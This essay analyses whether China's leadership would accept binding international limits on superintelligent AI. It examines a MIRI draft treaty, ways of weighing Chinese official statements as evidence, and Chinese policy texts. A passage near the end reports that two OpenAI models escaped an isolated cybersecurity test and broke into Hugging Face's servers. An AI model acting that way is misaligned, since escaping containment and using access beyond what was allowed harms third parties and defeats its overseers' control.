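# Would China's leadership accept binding limits on superintelligent AI? How to judge the evidence

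## What the objection claims and what a limit would ask of China

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at every cognitive task. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI they have built. Some of them want governments to adopt a binding limit, meaning a rule that forbids or caps some AI development and that states accept as an obligation. Declarations of principle, dialogues between officials and voluntary standards are not binding limits.

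The compliance objection is the usual answer to proposals for binding limits on superintelligent AI. It holds that limits are futile because China would refuse them, break them, or accept them only on terms that nobody else could accept. The objection is serious because a limit that left China out would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. It also contains the text of an agreement, so readers can check what China would be refusing.

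### The MIRI draft

Proposed limits vary widely in strictness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for companies to continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is far stricter and would halt progress toward superintelligence until the safety problems are solved, which might take decades.

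The United States and China would lead the coalition. Together they would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would hold a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor training. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while it adjusts a model. It measures hardware against the H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia.

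| Rule | Applies above | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ |
| Advance report, approval and monitoring | 10²² FLOP | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| Chips only in declared, monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents | Roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025 |

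Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training. The hardware rule supports this limit because, by their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

China would have to stop training models of the size its own companies already build. It would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years, a training run at a fixed cap would match one that had once needed nine times as much computation. The draft bans or controls work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, on more efficient AI chips and on ways of manufacturing them.

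The chip clauses may be the hardest for China to accept, because it has a young chip industry of its own. The Council could limit yearly chip output, and any transfer of chipmaking equipment between members would need consensus, so the United States could block it. Transfers of finished AI chips between members, however, would be presumed approved. That would favor China, since American export controls now restrict sales to it of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

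Within 120 days, China would submit a register of every cluster above the hardware threshold, listing the location, type and number of its chips, and would update it every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. For each training run above 10²² FLOP, it would hand over the code and let the coalition's staff examine the training data under supervision.

China would also have to admit American inspectors and auditors. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at such a run and approve it in writing, so an inspector from either country could stop a run in the other. American officials could interview Chinese researchers, perhaps with a Chinese official in the room, and place auditors in selected organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely, a clause the Communist Party seems unlikely to accept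 easily. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other members could still sabotage a project aimed at superintelligence or, as a last resort, attack it.

All of this binds the United States too, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. Their November draft also gives China more power over decisions than an earlier treaty draft did. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put a central agency under a council of 15 states that settled most matters by majority, with one vote for China. In the November draft, no Council decision passes without China's agreement. This weakens inspection. A short-notice search of a suspected hidden site, or challenge inspection, needs consensus on the Council, so either power could block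 a search of its own territory. The draft relies instead on each side's intelligence services, which both sides promise not to obstruct.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines how Beijing and Washington could reach this text in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then give notice of major training runs, and only later accept verified limits. A government might well accept the early steps but refuse foreign inspectors, so a "yes" or "no" from China needs to specify which steps it covers.

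### Refusal, cheating and terms

The compliance objection bundles together claims that need different evidence.

The simplest form of the objection is that China would not sign. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reported that both presidents had rejected the idea. For the Chinese side, it cited Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who called the American discussion "fear-mongering". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a South China Morning Post story, reported that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". These remarks are some evidence that China would refuse, but neither man was responding to an offer from the American government. Guo was commenting on a debate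 among Americans and Gao on appeals from company heads, and Gao advises the state but does not speak for it. Judging whether China would refuse requires knowing how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is and what they expect to gain from AI.

Other critics grant that China would sign but doubt that it would comply. The blunt version, common in online arguments, is that China would use the pause to build chip factories and then break out of the agreement, and the United States would discover too late that it had lost its lead. Amodei, who puts the worry more mildly, wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible" and to take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

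China's record under earlier treaties bears on this claim, and so does how much computing hardware a state can hide. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would break the 10²⁴ ban in about twelve days and reach 10²⁵, a level GPT-4 was the first model to pass, in about four months. Modest cheating therefore looks feasible under this draft. How dangerous it would be depends largely on whether secret research had also increased the capability gained from each operation.

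Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues for a pact that would not require trust, built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

The remaining claim is about the terms of a limit. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su, of the research group Omdia, as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. Su's point is about who shapes the pause, so it doesn't show that China would refuse any pause at all. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts told the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, that the American camps for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing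 China. Those experts could cite *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei proposes coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, that could look like a request to slow down while staying short of chips. What each side has demanded in talks, and what it has conceded before, would show whether they can agree on terms.

These claims are in tension. If cheating were easy, signing would constrain a government very little, and one acting in bad faith would have little reason to refuse. Strict inspection makes cheating harder, but it also makes signing more constraining, so a reluctant government may refuse or bargain harder over the terms. If China flatly refused an inspected limit, that would even be weak evidence that Beijing expected to have to keep its word.

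### What advocates answer

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same book's website, replies that a state which understood the danger would want the treaty for its own survival and would help enforce it. It argues that North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. It also argues that people who expect a country to defect are picturing leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, when the real odds are nothing like that.

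The temptation to cheat depends heavily on those odds. Suppose a leader could cheat without being caught. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the resulting system kills everyone, *W* the value of winning, and *D* the loss if everyone dies, with both measured relative to keeping the agreement. Cheating looks attractive when (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, which is the same as *D*/*W* < (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 5 percent, the right-hand side is 19, so the leader cheats unless everyone dying seems at least 19 times as bad as winning seems good. If *p* is 95 percent, it is 1/19, so cheating appeals only to a leader who thinks winning is more than 19 times as good as everyone dying is bad.

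The argument from survival is therefore sound for leaders who hold the belief but has little bearing on leaders who don't. Its proponents acknowledge that whether world leaders will come to hold it is an open question. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Advocates add that a coalition of frightened countries could pressure unconvinced ones. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can detect and deter holdouts. That argument may hold for a small state, but it does not apply to China, which Scher and colleagues treat as indispensable to any agreement and which would be one of the two powers applying the pressure.

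Another reply is that critics attack a proposal almost nobody makes, a limit that would bind the United States alone. A mutual limit would bind both countries or neither. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly proposes a bilateral, enforceable agreement, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China must also sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and says he does not want one country to stop and fall behind.

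The same confusion also appears outside satire. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. This is an objection to a mutual moratorium only with the further premise that China would refuse or cheat. Supporters of a slowdown often agree with Johnson about the unilateral case. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), for example, starts from the game theory of why slowing down alone does not work.

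Still, the complaint about straw men goes a little too far. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would limit their own pace, and its steps don't have to happen in sequence, so some slowing could come before China had agreed to anything. Critics can fairly ask what China would do in the meantime. The supporter in the dialogue also admits that refusal and secret defection are real worries, which talk of unilateral pauses keeps from being discussed.

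The last reply is that China has already shown willingness. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (April 2026, updated 13 October) claims that Beijing has shown a steady "willingness to engage" on international rules for AI since at least 2017, and supports the claim with 13 entries. Eight come from official texts and speeches, including warnings about loss of control from President Xi Jinping and a state standards committee. The other five concern a Chinese AI safety institute and individual academics, some of whom speak of human extinction.

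The memo lists footnoted quotations and signatures, and the reader is meant to infer China's disposition from their number and rank. It shows that Chinese officials do discuss these dangers, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would sign, because it collects only favourable statements. The October update omits Guo's "fear-mongering" remark, made a month earlier. None of the official entries accepts a cap on training or foreign inspectors in a data centre. The most concrete commitment, that AI should not control nuclear weapons, restricts a use of AI but not its development. A government willing to "engage" on governance could sign the MIRI draft, but it could equally spend years in meetings that produce no limit.

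The question that matters is whether China's leadership would accept a mutual, inspected limit on superintelligence if the United States offered one. Nobody has yet made them that offer, and most of the evidence on both sides addresses other questions, such as whether China likes a pause urged by American companies or whether its leaders worry about AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

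## How to weigh a statement, a rule or an act as evidence

China's leadership has never had to answer an offer of mutual, inspected limits, so readers have to infer its answer from what it has said and done for other reasons. Evidence helps only if a government willing to accept such limits would be more likely, or less likely, to produce it than an unwilling one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence given a willing government by its probability given an unwilling one. Evidence with a ratio near 1 should barely change a reader's estimate, however striking it looks. To estimate the ratio, it helps to know who issued a text, whom it was meant for and what the issuer gave up by issuing it.

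### Who speaks for the leadership

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, argues that the authority of an official Chinese comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. Journalists on a deadline tend to quote whichever Chinese source comments first. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), a guide that draws on Miller's work, gives the example of a Guardian headline about Chinese "state media" calling for plans to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market paper that belongs to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but does not speak for it.

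Miller and Paul Godwin set out that hierarchy in China Strategic Perspectives, a series from the US National Defense University. They designed it for interpreting military warnings, but it is useful for other subjects too. Among leaders, the Party's general secretary, the president and the premier rank highest (Xi holds the first two posts), followed by other Politburo members and vice premiers, then ministers, then provincial chiefs. The foreign ministry has its own hierarchy, in which a statement in the name of the whole government ranks highest, followed by a ministry statement, a spokesperson's statement and a comment at a press briefing. Guo Jiakun's "fear-mongering" remark belongs to one of the two lowest levels, so it is official but falls far short of a decision by the leadership to refuse a treaty.

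These ladders leave out regulators, standards bodies, advisers and companies. The table below adds them, in rough order of authority.

| Source | What publication usually signifies | What it does not signify |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee (the Party's top leaders) and Xi's own texts | The leadership's agreed line | Consent to a treaty that the text does not mention |
| State Council (China's cabinet) | Instructions that officials must follow | A promise to other countries |
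| Ministries | The official position in the ministry's own field | A fresh decision by the top leaders |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI | Rules that companies must obey | A position on treaties |
| TC260, a standards committee that the CAC guides | What regulators and technical experts are considering | A binding rule |
| *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Ideas that the Party wants officials to study | The leadership's backing for every signed article |
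| State newspapers | The Central Committee's view, if it is a *People's Daily* editorial; otherwise, mostly opinion that the censors tolerate | Government policy, if it is a signed column or the *Global Times* |
| Advisers | Views that may reach the leaders | The leaders' agreement |
| Company heads | The company's interests and what it can safely say | Government policy |

The order is only rough. A *People's Daily* editorial outranks anything from TC260 on policy, but a TC260 document is a better guide to future technical standards. In *Qiushi*, the name on an article matters as much as the journal. An article by Xi counts as Xi's own text, while one by a scholar has less authority than commentary that a committee has approved. The authority of the November 2026 *Qiushi* article also depends on who wrote it.

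In Chinese politics, documents approved by a committee have traditionally carried more weight than one leader's words. Xi's dominance has probably narrowed that gap. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, counted close to 600 *People's Daily* headlines naming Xi in 2025, more than three times as many as named the premier, Li Qiang.

The Washington think tank CSIS explains that State Council notices are policy directives sent to every level of government. Their wording matters because some invite officials to experiment, while others forbid something or set a quota. A quota on AI training would be far stronger evidence that the leadership would accept binding limits than an invitation to explore safety measures.

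It also matters which version of a leader's words is in circulation. Officials vet what Chinese media publish, so Godwin and Miller treat those versions as authoritative and handle foreign reports with more caution. By that standard, Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" needs a Chinese text to confirm it. Even a vetted version may be only a summary. Before 2026, Xi's richest remarks on AI came at Politburo study sessions, where experts brief the top leaders. Outsiders saw only summaries of these, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. (DigiChina is a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.)

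Much of the argument among officials never becomes public. According to Miller in *Valedictory*, China's public media mostly announce and explain decisions that leaders have already made, while restricted internal publications carry the competing views that inform those decisions. Experts publish rival opinions on foreign policy, but Miller asks whether these matter politically before a leader takes them up.

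Leaders' speeches sometimes contain hints of experts' influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) inferred from one of Xi's speeches that the experts behind CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety institute, might be influencing the leadership. Similar language in a leader's speech is better evidence of the leadership's views than the experts' own statements, though a leader can use an adviser's phrase without adopting the adviser's policy.

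### Whom the text addresses

A government risks little by telling foreigners what they want to hear, but it risks more by giving its own officials insincere instructions, because the officials may carry them out.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, considered whether a TC260 safety framework was meant for a foreign or a domestic audience. Its official English translation suggested a foreign one. But TC260 released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the previous edition had led to new Chinese standards. They concluded that the framework mainly addressed people inside China, which made it more likely to reflect real thinking about the risks. They also thought it laid no groundwork for a specific international agreement. So a text can be written mainly for a domestic audience, and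 show sincere concern about AI, without showing any willingness to let foreigners enforce a limit.

Xi's Shanghai speech is harder to weigh as evidence because it had several audiences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that visiting heads of state and leaders of international organisations attended the opening ceremony, and Arcesati thinks Xi was addressing both the nation and the world. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that Xi's promises to respect other cultures were not aimed at policymakers in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that someone at the conference similarly saw a signal that developing countries could rely on China. If they are right, Xi's call for global governance was partly a bid for those countries' support, which makes it weaker evidence of how China would answer an American proposal to halt.

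Other texts are aimed at the American public. In 2025 the *People's Daily* ran commentaries on tariffs under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like the Chinese for "voice of China". The Lowy Institute found that these commentaries cited American voices and economic history to influence the debate in the United States. Chinese commentary on an AI slowdown could serve the same purpose, whether it praises the idea or attacks it.

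Translation can make a statement's subject unclear, as well as its audience. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", according to a note in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 study session. "Controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese call for "safe and controllable" AI may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence.

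### What the act costs

A costly signal is an act that a government unwilling to accept limits would lose a lot by faking. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment before an audience that will punish them for breaking it, or they can sink costs by bearing them up front, as when they mobilise troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs, which the government bears later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start but can offset by what it does later.

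*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of all four. A stronger version of each example would bear more directly on a binding limit.

- **Tying hands:** CSET's examples include a public commitment to test AI models. Xi could promise, in a speech to Chinese officials, that China will stop large training runs if the United States does.
- **Sunk costs:** A government can build expensive testing facilities or require licences for algorithms. China could pay to equip its data centres for foreign inspection before any treaty exists.
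- **Installment costs:** Here the examples are continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres. China could agree to years of inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** Money spent on AI models that people can interpret is a cost now that may pay off later. China could deposit assets with a third party and recover them by keeping its promise.

In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a commitment more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

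An expensive act is evidence that a government would accept a treaty only if the act is harder for an unwilling government than for a willing one. For example, Sheehan and Singer identify control over political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A Chinese government with no interest in a treaty would still have reasons to license algorithms, so the licences would be weak evidence of its attitude to one.

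Tying hands is also harder to judge in China. Fearon's mechanism depends on a domestic audience that can punish a leader, and Xi faces no competitive elections. Godwin and Miller think that nationalist opinion online can restrain Chinese leaders. But that audience would probably be angrier at Xi if he made a concession to Washington than if he later broke it. If so, the main political risk for Xi would be in making the concession publicly.

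Powerful AI weakens all these signals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such AI to destroy them, and much of its reasoning also applies to a China that might sign a limit and then cheat. Let *H* be what an honest government gains from being believed, and *K* what a cheat gains. A sunk cost *C* distinguishes them only if *K* < *C* ≤ *H*, because then only the honest government would accept it. But the cheat may have more to gain, because it gets both the other side's restraint and a chance at dominance. If *K* is larger than *H*, the cheat will accept any sunk cost that the honest government would, so no value of *C* can distinguish them.

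A penalty for breaking the promise avoids this problem, since a government that keeps its word never faces it. But the penalty must outweigh what a government hopes to gain by cheating, and a country with superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore it. Patell and Guest add that a government's aims can change with its leaders, which matters for a halt that could last decades. Acts that require sacrifice are therefore better evidence that China would sign a limit than that it would keep one. Private assurances from diplomats are weaker evidence still. Patell and Guest class them as "cheap talk", which is noisy evidence but not worthless.

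Signals can also conflict. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model while Xi was in Shanghai calling for AI to stay under human control, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. CSET warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from their governments, so a company's release is uncertain evidence of what the state intends.

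### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China. Suppose a reader starts out believing there is a 25 percent chance that the leadership would accept a mutual, inspected limit, which is odds of 1 to 3. When new evidence arrives, the reader multiplies those odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a leader calls for global cooperation on AI safety, and that 90 percent of willing governments and 75 percent of unwilling ones would do the same. The ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so the odds rise from 1/3 to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent.

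| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate moves from 25% to |
|---|---|---|
| One such statement | 1.2 | 29% |
| Ten statements, wrongly counted as independent | 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 | 67% |
| One costly act (30% of willing governments, 5% of unwilling) | 6 | 67% |
| No costly act, despite a clear opportunity | 70/95 ≈ 0.74 | 20% |

Raising the estimate to 67 percent after ten statements is a mistake, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each statement adds new information. Godwin and Miller note that all Chinese leaders are expected to present a unified position on foreign policy. Once they have settled on a position, even an unwilling government will keep repeating it. If 99 percent of willing governments and 97 percent of unwilling ones would repeat it each time, nine repetitions would raise the estimate only from 29 to about 32 percent.

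A single major concession, such as opening a large data centre to American inspectors, would justify an estimate of 67 percent on these assumptions. That estimate depends mostly on the guess that only 5 percent of unwilling governments would make such a concession. If the true figure were 15 percent, the ratio would fall to 2 and the estimate would reach only 40 percent. Nobody can measure such figures for China. As ChinaFile puts it, outsiders know "shockingly little" about the people who make decisions in Beijing. The arithmetic is still useful because anyone who finds a statement impressive has to estimate how often an unwilling government would make it.

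### Common errors

A long list of similar quotations often means that someone has counted repetitions of one position as separate evidence. MIRI's memo, for example, quotes three statements of largely the same position: Li Qiang's call for a governance framework with broad consensus, the foreign ministry's call in the same month for a widely recognised one, and Xi's call a year later for a consensus-based one.

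A change of wording can be more informative. Miller notes that for years Chinese media listed agriculture first among the "four modernizations", the country's development goals. In February 1981 they suddenly put industry first and kept it there, which showed that someone had made a deliberate choice. By the same reasoning, Xi's mention of "loss of control" in Shanghai deserves more attention than another call for consensus. Arcesati believes it was Xi's first known reference to that risk for AI in particular.

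When a quotation is very short or contains an ellipsis, readers should check what the rest of the sentence said. In April 2025, Xi spoke of AI's "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks together, so a supporter of limits could quote only the risks and an opponent only the opportunities. Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session where he spoke also stressed different passages. Scott Singer saw Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, while Paul Triolo read the session as "game on for AI supremacy".

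A paraphrase can also claim more than the quotation beside it. The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo introduced a quotation from Xi with the claim that he had warned that AI could escape human control. The October version kept the quotation but dropped that claim. Readers can check the quotation's context in *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua. That context includes the order of Xi's proposals. The Gansu provincial government's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* lists openness and innovation first and control of the risks second.

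Another error is to treat China as having a single view, usually by writing "China wants" and citing one ministry or professor as evidence. Among prominent Chinese scientists, Gao Wen puts development first, while Yi Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2013) described a system that is neither monolithic nor rigidly hierarchical, in which leaders and institutions compete at every level.

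An old quotation may reflect official priorities that have since changed. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think its technology and economy are.

Finally, silence is weak evidence of refusal when nobody has made an offer. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that the public summary of the April 2025 session mentioned neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence. She thought the leaders might have little interest in these ideas, or might not want to put them at the centre of a public text. Silence from company heads is even weaker evidence. Lawfare describes them as quietly building AI tools in a state that suppresses dissent, rather than advising Beijing on what to do about AI.

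Without an offer, willing and unwilling governments would both be silent about accepting one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a 25 percent estimate that China's government is willing stays at 25 percent. Silence after a formal American proposal would be stronger evidence. If 20 percent of willing governments and 60 percent of unwilling ones would leave the proposal unanswered for a year, a year of silence would cut the estimate to 10 percent.

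## What official documents and speeches propose

The case that China would accept a limit relies heavily on what its officials have said publicly since 2023. In speeches and documents, they warn that AI could escape human control, call for common rules, and demand equal access to the technology and an end to barriers such as export controls. A binding limit would require an obligation to stop or cap development, and none of the main texts contains one, including the declaration that China signed alongside the United States.

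| Text | Loss of control | Common rules | Access and barriers | Stop or cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council, July 2023 | AI could become a "runaway wild horse" | Risk warnings; testing over a system's whole life | Against technology barriers | None, but people should be able to stop a system |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should stay under human control | Talks on a UN institution | Equal right to develop AI; against monopolies | None |
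| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm | Joint study of risks; national policies | Help for developing countries | None |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | A possible "Pandora's Box" | "Robust rules" under the UN | All countries should take part | None, but condemns reckless competition |
| Li Qiang's speech and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Safety risks in general | A framework with broad consensus | Complaint about scarce chips; aid | None |
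| Xi Jinping in Shanghai, July 2026 | Measures to prevent it | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Against "overstretching" national security; aid | None |

### The texts of 2023

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke at a Security Council briefing on AI in July 2023. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he asked for ways to detect and respond to risks, and for testing throughout an AI system's life, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments".

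Zhang Jun's request for a stop button comes closer to a halt than any other phrase in these texts, and advocates of limits like it. But a stop button acts on a system that already exists, so a state could satisfy his request in full by building a superintelligence with an off switch. People who expect a superintelligence to keep anyone from using the switch will conclude that nobody should build one, but he didn't draw that conclusion. He also spoke of regulating AI's development, which is closer to what a treaty would do, but he didn't name anything the rules would forbid. In the same speech he accused some developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and putting up technology barriers to hold others back.

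The foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and Chinese writers were still citing it in 2026. The ministry asked states to keep AI under human control, test it, and manage it more strictly where the risk is higher. It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks.

The Initiative also states that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering AI, the thousand-li horse"), a *People's Daily* commentary (Meng, 2026), repeated this principle almost word for word. The principle doesn't strictly rule out a cap, because a universal ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations would restrict everyone's right equally. The ministry also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt supply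 chains, whereas the MIRI draft would let the United States block transfers of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing could quote the Initiative more easily against that clause than against the training cap.

Two weeks later, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and named problems of control as a possible cause. They agreed to study the risks together while each country made its own policies.

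The United States also signed the declaration, and few people would conclude from such language that it is ready to cap training. The same language is no better evidence that China is.

### Calls for a framework in 2025

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang warned that if countries continued their "reckless competition", the result would be a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Ding is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, so his words carry much more weight than an ambassador's.

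Proposals for a limit rest on a similar diagnosis, that the race itself creates the danger. Ding's remedy was much looser than those proposals. He wanted all countries and the relevant international organisations to discuss "robust rules", with the UN at the centre, but he didn't say what the rules should restrict. A discussion among all countries would also be a slow way to reach the kind of agreement in the MIRI draft, which starts from a bargain between Beijing and Washington.

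Six months later Premier Li Qiang told the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should form a governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". He proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. He also complained that AI chips were in short supply and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. MIRI quotes only its call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". Much of the rest is about digital infrastructure, data, technical standards, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. On safety, the plan proposes testing, tiered management, shared information about risks and joint emergency response. Sharing information could eventually lead to the advance notice of large training runs that MIRI wants as an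 early step. But the plan leaves sharing voluntary, and information about risks is much less sensitive than a company's training plans.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's speech at the same conference on 17 July 2026 outranks all the earlier texts. Its four parts cover openness and innovation, safety and control, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. In the part on safety, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control.

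*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"; Zhang Hongshi, 2026), a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, expands on Xi's passage and makes clearer what it might mean in practice. Zhang, the president and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants safety requirements at every stage from development to retirement. High-risk systems would need close monitoring, audit trails and a human fallback. High-risk applications would have to pass safety assessments and meet conditions for market entry, and a "negative list" would set out the red lines. Countries would cooperate on risk assessment, technical standards, safety testing and emergency response, provided that China protected its own security and development interests.

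A negative list is a familiar tool of Chinese regulation and could naturally include a ban on training above a certain size. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy, proposes no such ban and couldn't commit the state to one. A list from a national regulator that capped the size of training runs would be much better evidence than another speech.

Xi also said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a thousand-li horse, a legendary Chinese horse that can cover about 500 kilometres in a day. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let AI, this thousand-li horse, run both fast and steadily"), a commentary posted on the Party journal's website two days later, warns against both stagnation, which it describes as stability without speed, and recklessness, which it describes as speed without stability. It adds that clear rules are valuable partly because they give companies the confidence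 to invest. On this view, safety makes fast development possible, and a halt lasting decades would look like stagnation.

An accident at the American company OpenAI soon tested this position. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test. A week after Xi's speech, Zhong (2026) discussed the case on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong cited AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, along with fellow researcher Yann LeCun's doubts, and concluded that more and more people see the risk as real.

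Unlike supporters of a halt, however, Zhong argued for speeding up governance while developing AI, and said the answer was "definitely not" to refuse to develop and use it. Zhong also criticized the European Union for strict regulation that holds back innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong did ask leading companies to develop AI prudently, and the commentary was not a reply to any treaty proposal. But it shows that a Chinese writer can take loss of control seriously and still reject a general halt. Advocates of limits tend to quote only the warning, which leaves out Zhong's opposition to a halt.

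Meng used the same American loss-of-control incident to praise Chinese open models and argue for spreading Chinese technology more widely. According to Meng, safeguards on several closed models prevented Hugging Face's engineers from using them to analyse the attack, so the engineers used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Xi's demands about access were at least as prominent as the warnings. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, led with his call for shared development and his objection to "overstretching" national security. He also urged countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above others'. The report describes this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and gives American-led restrictions on advanced technology as background.

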